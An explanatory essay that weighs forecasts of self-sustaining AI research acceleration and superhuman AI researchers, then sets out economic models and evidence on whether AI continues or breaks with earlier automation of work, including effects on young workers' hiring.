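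The 9% estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and people tend to overestimate such gains. Cunningham and colleagues also find ample evidence that the return has been rising. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but don't rule out that it could become so soon.

Naam, in a guest post for the economics writer Noah Smith, sees a much larger gap. He calculates, partly from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July alone.

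On METR's benchmark tasks, by contrast, Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of about three hours. A projection from ECI scores gives GPT-6 Astra about 11 hours, about 44 times OpenAI's research figure. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but Naam is right that the gap is remarkable. He also notes that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the research tasks in a chart from Anthropic, but completed none of them autonomously.

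These figures are good evidence that AI is far from running a research programme alone. They are weaker evidence of how much it speeds up research, because an assistant who needs frequent correction can still save a lot of time. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI even though people still direct the work. Naam is less cautious than his figures suggest. He expects faster progress than in nearly any other technology, and superhuman ability in fields where computers can check the answers. He doubts only that AI will improve itself into general superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

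The philosopher David Thorstad argues against a singularity on the grounds of diminishing returns and bottlenecks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites him when it calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. Solid evidence supports the argument from diminishing returns, such as the 18-fold rise in the number of researchers needed to double chip density. But the argument can't settle the question alone, because a fast-growing supply of AI systems that do research could make up for the growing difficulty.

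Bottlenecks are harder to get around. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible ones:

- human researchers, if AI systems lack the judgment to choose good research questions
- computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers or for training new models
- high-quality data

In the first made-up case, the loop through more capable AI has an elasticity of 0.75. If a shortage of computing power for experiments later reduced it to below 0.5, the total would fall below 1, and self-sustaining acceleration would end. Rising revenue could pay for more chips and data, which would relieve some bottlenecks, but building factories and power stations takes years.

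Measured progress can't show directly whether a company has passed the threshold for self-sustaining improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a "reproduction number" for AI research, similar to the one used to tell whether an epidemic is growing. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements in later rounds. A company could pass 1 before anyone saw an acceleration, because the effects take time to build up. It could also progress very quickly while staying below 1, for example if its researchers became more productive for other reasons. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic doubled is therefore compatible with a reproduction number above or below 1.

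### Forecasts after METR's report

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the well-known AI 2027 scenario, changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report, having made smaller changes earlier in the year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly.

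Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The table shows their main methods.

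| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
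| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These results are less independent than they look, because several of the methods depend on METR's report or on self-reports from AI company staff. The February date becomes later if the model must also match a speed-up from AI of only 1.2x in May 2026.

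Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it did historically. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Either their model was badly wrong or METR's central estimate is too high. METR would not be surprised if the overall acceleration were only 1.3x, which would be much closer to what the forecasters expected. They looked for the error in their model but reached no strong conclusion, which is a reason to be cautious about dates that depend on it.

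Other forecasters are less confident. Zvi, who writes the thezvi newsletter, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. In a discussion with Kokotajlo reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. According to METR's *Notes*, a simple model by Thomas Kwa predicted in February 2026 that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

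Forecasts of a fast-growing quantity vary widely because small differences in its growth rate compound. Even so, Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that governments should do much the same thing whether the chance is 20% or 50%, since either is high enough to require a serious plan.

### Christiano's forecast

Christiano's earlier view was that AI would take off gradually, and his forecasts from November 2026 show how a gradual takeoff differs from a slow one. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues without a slowdown. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), a series of public lectures, he says he expects capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but says he speaks for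 himself.

He mainly compares machine learning with mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his argument that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had. He thinks progress in machine learning could speed up similarly. The field is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power for experiments, but it also attracts far more money and attention.

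The comparison shows that a whole field can change within months, but mathematics is an unusually favourable case. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, whereas testing a new training method may require an expensive experiment. Such experiments are one bottleneck that could keep the research loop below the threshold.

Christiano's forecast is consistent with his earlier view. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to what he might have described in 2016. Christiano's gradualism was mainly a claim that each system would improve only modestly on the one before. If such improvements arrive every few months and shorten the wait for the next, they can lead to superintelligence very quickly without any single leap.

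The new forecast is hard to reconcile with his 2018 test for a slow takeoff, which requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and doubled output within the following year, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first. The takeoff would count as fast under his definition, even if AI research had advanced in small steps throughout.

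Superintelligence might not affect output that quickly. If people and institutions took several years to put it to use, output could still double over four years first, and the takeoff would be slow by this test.

### A series of disruptions

Genewein and colleagues examine what might happen after AI reaches human level. They informally define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They describe four routes to it, which can operate at the same time: larger versions of existing systems, new kinds of AI, large groups of cooperating systems, and recursive self-improvement.

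Much of their case depends on "effective compute", a measure that counts more efficient algorithms as if they were additional chips. They estimate that each year chips improve by about 1.5x, spending on chips grows by 2.5x, and algorithms become 3x as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11x a year, which they round down to 10x. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. They can't say whether capabilities would grow just as fast, because each further gain may require far more compute than the last.

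AI could bring great changes even if the best systems stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a given AI task falls at least fourfold each year, without any growth in spending. At that rate, work that now uses $1 billion of computing would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Many people could then afford work that only the richest companies can pay for today. Genewein and colleagues call this "cognitive industrialization" and compare it with mechanical industrialization.

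They conclude that, if AI progress keeps accelerating, it may be wrong to picture human-level AI as one transformative step change. It might be better described as a series of disruptions, as AI leads to breakthroughs in one field after another. Each field might change abruptly while the world as a whole changed continuously. They treat this as a serious possibility, not a firm forecast. The pattern resembles the spread of steam power from one use to the next, although the intervals could be far shorter.

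Genewein and colleagues also attribute most algorithmic improvement to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs such as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest the opposite, because nearly three-quarters of the gain they measured came from the transformer. If progress depends on rare inventions like it, the disruptions could be less evenly spaced than a steady tenfold rise in effective compute implies.

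In August 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk claimed that the singularity had arrived. Gary Marcus disputed this. If "singularity" means self-sustaining acceleration, the claim conflicts with a calculation by Cunningham and colleagues a month later, which put the loop below the threshold for such acceleration. The claim is harder to dismiss if the word means change too fast for people to forecast or follow. Under the AI Futures Project's model, there had been less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that the project inferred three months later. But one failed forecast doesn't show that nobody can forecast AI, and researchers at Anthropic could still follow the work well enough to direct it.

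## Work and whether AI extends earlier automation

Most people will encounter AI through their jobs, however fast AI research goes. Machines have been taking over human work for centuries. In economists' standard model of that process, whether AI continues it or breaks with it depends mostly on the work that machines still can't do.

### How the remaining tasks limit output

The model treats work as a set of tasks. Farming, for example, includes ploughing, sowing and threshing. Firms use people for a task until a machine becomes cheaper, and automation means machines take over more and more tasks.

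Suppose a product requires ten tasks of one hour each. If a machine does nine of them instantly, the product takes one hour instead of ten, so each worker can make ten times as many. Making the machine better at those nine tasks would add nothing, because they already take no time. Output per worker can rise further only if something speeds up the tenth task.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a more general formula. If tasks that account for a share s of all costs become free and unlimited while everything else stays the same, output grows by a factor of

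(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(ε ÷ (1 − ε))

The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With ε at 0.5, the exponent is 1, and a share of 90% gives the tenfold gain in the example. When ε is below 1, every task is essential. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links" and set ε at 0.3.

| Share of costs that becomes free and unlimited | Output if ε is 0.3 | Output if ε is 0.5 | Output if ε is 0.75 |
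|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| 33% | 1.19x | 1.5x | 3.4x |
| 90% | 2.7x | 10x | 1,000x |
| 99% | 7.2x | 100x | 1,000,000x |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so even unlimited free software would make the country only 1% or 2% richer at the lower values of ε. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at roughly a third of the economy. With ε at 0.3, making it unlimited would raise output by less than a fifth. But the formula leaves the people who used to do that work idle. If they moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the gain would be nearly 50%.

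Computers are the best example of weak links. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide what the computer should calculate.

### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Output doesn't jump when a machine takes over a task, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later because, by their estimates, machines get better at a task by about 4% a year and people by 0.5%. After twenty years, the machine does about 2.2 times as much as it did at first, while a worker would do 1.1 times as much.

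Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the country would have missed at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. On this account, past growth was gradual, as machines took over many tasks in small steps. However, the measurements behind the estimate are weak. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's figure, the lower bound on the machines' yearly advantage in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

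### When no tasks remain, or machines do the research

If people must still do 5% of tasks, free and unlimited machines for the other 95% raise output 3.6-fold when ε is 0.3, and growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. The table's last row differs from the others because machines can do every task, so output no longer depends on labour. Machines can then build more and better machines, and growth explodes.

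In a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, bottlenecks may hold growth back, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek also drew attention to the possibility of explosive growth.

Jones and Tonetti add research to their model with the formula

new ideas per year = q × research spending ÷ (stock of ideas)²

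Once the stock of ideas has doubled, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes eight times as much research spending. But new ideas also improve machines, which then take over more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more research.

In the first of two simulated futures, machines improve at the pace seen in private business over the past 70 years, and economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, reaches about 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

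In the slower scenario, economic growth is almost the same for 75 years whether or not machines will eventually do every task. Present growth figures therefore can't show whether growth will explode.

The model probably makes the acceleration too slow, because it assumes that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. Under that assumption, machines can't automate research any sooner than other work. But AI research may be among the first kinds of work that AI can do alone.

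In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow for, and economic growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model by Davidson and others in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines eventually take over all tasks, even when every task is essential, as long as more data keeps improving them.

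In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links, the tasks that limit total output because they haven't been automated. Both sides can accept the formula for this limit, but they differ over how long it will take to automate the last few tasks. The history of other machines provides little evidence about that, because no earlier machine came close to doing everything.

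### Crashing waves and rising tides

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT studied how AI's success rate depends on the length of a task. If success drops steeply as tasks get longer, a modest improvement takes models from usually failing to usually succeeding on a narrow group of tasks, which the researchers call a crashing wave. If success drops only slightly, an improvement raises the success rate a little on nearly all tasks at once, like a rising tide.

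The researchers started with 18,786 tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. GPT-4 classified 63% of them as tasks where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote examples of these tasks, each at most about 150 words long and with all the information needed to complete it. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words.

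People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. An answer counted as a success if it scored 7 or more, meaning a manager would find it at least minimally sufficient without edits. The first version of the study, in March 2026, used more than 17,000 ratings, and the July version used 60,845 ratings on 6,648 tasks.

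About 60% of the answers succeeded, and length made surprisingly little difference. Mertens and colleagues fitted the formula

log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(time a person needs)

where log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They found a slope, β, of −0.27. The same calculation on METR's data gave −1.08. The table shows what these slopes imply for a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks.

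| Time a person needs | Success with the MIT slope | Success with the slope from METR's data |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

If a model's time horizon grew tenfold, its success rate on ten-hour tasks would rise to what it had been on one-hour tasks. The gain would be 7 percentage points with the MIT slope and 26 with the steeper one, so the same growth in time horizon can look gradual in one set of tasks and abrupt in the other.

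Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference:

- METR's tasks include some that take only seconds, but without the shortest ones the slope is still −0.99.
- The workers' estimates of task length could be wrong, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap.
- Combining models of different ability can flatten a curve, but the curves for individual models in the MIT data are also fairly flat.

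They think the kind of task matters more. Most of METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, have a definite right answer, while office tasks often have many acceptable answers. Longer tasks may also contain more steps that depend on one another, so that one mistake ruins the result. Such dependence could be less common in ordinary office work than in METR's tests.

The subject alone can't be the reason, since the MIT slope for computing and mathematical occupations is −0.29, almost the same as for all occupations. The test's format may well be part of the reason. A week of real work involves finding information, using other software and talking to colleagues, none of which fits into a 150-word description and a 700-word answer. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their format leaves out such work. If AI fails most often at that work, their curve is flatter than the one employers would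 see.

Progress can be fast even when the curve is flat. In the MIT data, the length of task that the best models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tests. But a flat curve inflates this growth, because a small rise in success corresponds to a huge increase in task length. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the failure rate, which halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

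The March version projected success rates of 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029. The July version projects 88% to 97% by 2030, but nearly perfect results at the quality of an average worker only around 2035. Mertens and colleagues regard their projections as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, so it can't show whether a wave has arrived since.

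An AI system that succeeds at each task 95% of the time may still be unable to replace a worker, because it would complete ten tasks in a row only about 60% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case for continuity. They call AI "normal", by which they mean that it will change the economy the way electricity did, over decades and through many decisions by people and institutions. They still compare its importance to that of the Industrial Revolution.

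Narayanan set out the argument in a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He divides the process into four stages: better models, products that use them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work, which is the slowest. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a central steam engine with an electric generator. They took about 40 years to work out that electricity could bring power to any point in a factory, which let them arrange the building around an assembly line. Steam took even longer to affect British growth.

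Narayanan also argues that companies have good reasons to be cautious. An AI system that succeeds 70% of the time may always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can safely use it for those. Or it may fail unpredictably on any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Both kinds of system would get the same score on most tests. When his team measured reliability separately, it had improved by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy had risen dramatically.

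Software engineering illustrates Narayanan's view of jobs. Programmers decide what to build, write the code, and test, deliver and maintain it. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, a programmer could finish 1.5 times as much. Employment would grow if the lower cost led customers to order more than 1.5 times as much software. He reports that the number of radiologists has grown despite predictions that AI would replace them, and that the number of translators has stayed roughly stable.

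He says that this framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one from recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any achievement in a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work. A system that designed its own successor would still have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. He also thinks AI is far from human creativity, partly because nobody knows how to test for it. AI's recent results in mathematics are some evidence against that view.

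In September 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, made a broader case for continuity in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*. The paper traces the mathematics of neural networks to the 1940s and machine learning to the 1950s, and attributes recent progress to more data and cheaper computing rather than a fundamental breakthrough. ITIF expects no sharp boundary between today's AI and AGI, and doubts that AI will change society even as much as electricity did.

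ITIF is right that the ideas behind AI have a long history, but that doesn't rule out a jump, just as the long history of physics didn't rule out the atomic bomb. ITIF's account leaves out the transformer, which was a step change in design. ITIF concludes that gradual progress calls for gradual regulation, but this follows only if the progress is also slow.

### The case for a break

Earlier machines could each do only a few kinds of work, so people moved to tasks that machines did badly. A language model can do parts of law, accounting, programming and customer service, and a new version can be better at all of them within months. Training another lawyer takes years, but a company can run another copy of a model for the price of the computing power, which is falling quickly. If new kinds of work appeared, AI might learn them before people could retrain.

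The MIT study supports this argument, though it is usually taken as reassuring. Mertens and colleagues warn that workers may find it hard to escape automation by moving to text-based tasks that AI does less well, because AI is getting better at those too. In 2024 the best models succeeded on about 67% of the shortest tasks and 44% of the longest. At the projected pace, models would close a gap of that size in two to three years. Steamships, by contrast, took over short routes decades before long ones, which gave sailors time to adjust.

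AI could also automate invention, including the invention of machines for tasks that it can't do itself. Earlier machines helped inventors, but people still had to come up with the ideas. If AI came up with them instead, it could work directly on the weak links that have limited the effect of other technologies.

This argument is harder to apply to work that doesn't consist of text. More than a third of the tasks in the government's database failed the 10% test, many of them physical. If every task cost the same and AI did all the tasks that passed for free, Jones and Tonetti's formula would give a one-off gain in output of only about 50%. A lasting break therefore depends on whether AI leads quickly to capable robots, and on whether customers and regulators accept machines in jobs such as nursing and teaching.

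*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that reliability and slow adoption matter but says Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to understate AI's impact. Past delays don't show how long the next one will be, especially if AI can help with the reorganisation.

### Adoption and measured output

Surveys of AI use by firms differ widely in their results and in what they count as use. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported in late 2025 that 11% of American workers were at firms that had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, a share that had fallen slightly. At about the same time, a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries, which counted any use at all, found that 69% of firms used some form of AI, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026).

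*How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026) reports that the share of small American businesses using AI rose from 23% in 2023 to 66% in 2026, based on a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

Using AI is also much easier than reorganising a firm around it. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed former participants in its programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their main operations. Of the users, 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce. The participants aren't typical of small businesses, but the gap between use and full integration fits Narayanan's distinction between early adoption and reorganisation.

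The effects on output have been small so far. In the four-country survey, 89% of firms reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. The average gain in sales per employee was 0.29%. For the following three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%. These figures are managers' estimates, and the survey ended in January 2026, before the most capable current models came out.

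*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) gives one reason why capable AI may add little at first. The gains depend on both the order of tasks and how many of them AI can do, because handing work between people and machines takes time.

Suppose a job has six tasks in sequence and AI can do three of them. If those are the second, third and fourth, a person hands the work over once and takes it back once. If they are the first, third and fifth, the work goes back to a person three times. When AI then learns to do the second and fourth tasks, it can do the first five in a row, and most of the handovers disappear. Steady progress in AI could therefore produce a threshold effect within a firm.

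### Young workers

The clearest sign of change is in hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after accounting for firm-wide changes. Employment of experienced workers was stable.

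In an August 2026 update, the gap in young people's employment between occupations more exposed to AI and other occupations was 19%. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026) reports that young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the others. Across all ages, there was little or no difference between the two groups.

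According to Newsit's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report on the update, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and kept widening until June 2026. This looks like a gradual change rather than a sudden break. The gap comes mainly from fewer new hires, so it barely shows in total employment. If new entrants normally replace 3% of an occupation's workers each year, hiring a fifth fewer of them reduces total employment by only 0.6% a year.

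Other countries show a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, while total employment at firms that used AI intensively was no different from elsewhere. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*, 94% of the jobs that young South Koreans lost between 2022 and 2026 were in highly exposed industries. It also cites a Goldman Sachs finding that employment in American call centres is 39% below its earlier trend. That is a much larger fall than Narayanan's examples suggest, although Goldman Sachs does not attribute all of it to AI.

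The Stanford researchers don't claim to have proved that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds* describes two other explanations from Federal Reserve researchers. Employers have cut hiring overall while keeping their existing staff, and they may be reluctant to train beginners who work remotely. AI probably contributes, because the decline is concentrated in occupations where people use it to automate work rather than to assist workers, but nobody has reliably measured how much of the decline it caused.

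### Observations that would tell the two views apart

Fewer entry-level jobs and flat productivity fit both views, since a break from earlier automation could also begin this way. The table lists developments on which the two views differ.

| Observation | If AI extends earlier automation | If AI breaks with it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that AI does without supervision | Few, because deciding and checking still take people | More each year, in many occupations |
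| Experienced workers in exposed occupations | Employment holds up as demand grows | Employment and pay fall in many occupations at about the same time |
| Reorganisation of firms around AI | Takes decades | Takes a few years |
| American economic growth in 2030 | Still about 2% | About 6%, if the whole economy behaves like the computer industry |

The evidence currently favors the continuity view on the first of these points. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI can't yet fully do any job that existed in 2022, even translation or customer support. Employment among experienced workers has also held up so far.

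Economic growth of 6% in 2030 would be strong evidence for a break, but 2% would not rule one out, because in Jones and Tonetti's model growth explodes only after machines take over the last essential tasks. AI's reliability on whole jobs should change before growth does. If its failure rate on them began to halve every few months, companies would have much less reason to keep people in charge of the remaining steps, and the history of electricity's adoption would be a poor guide to how long companies take to reorganise.
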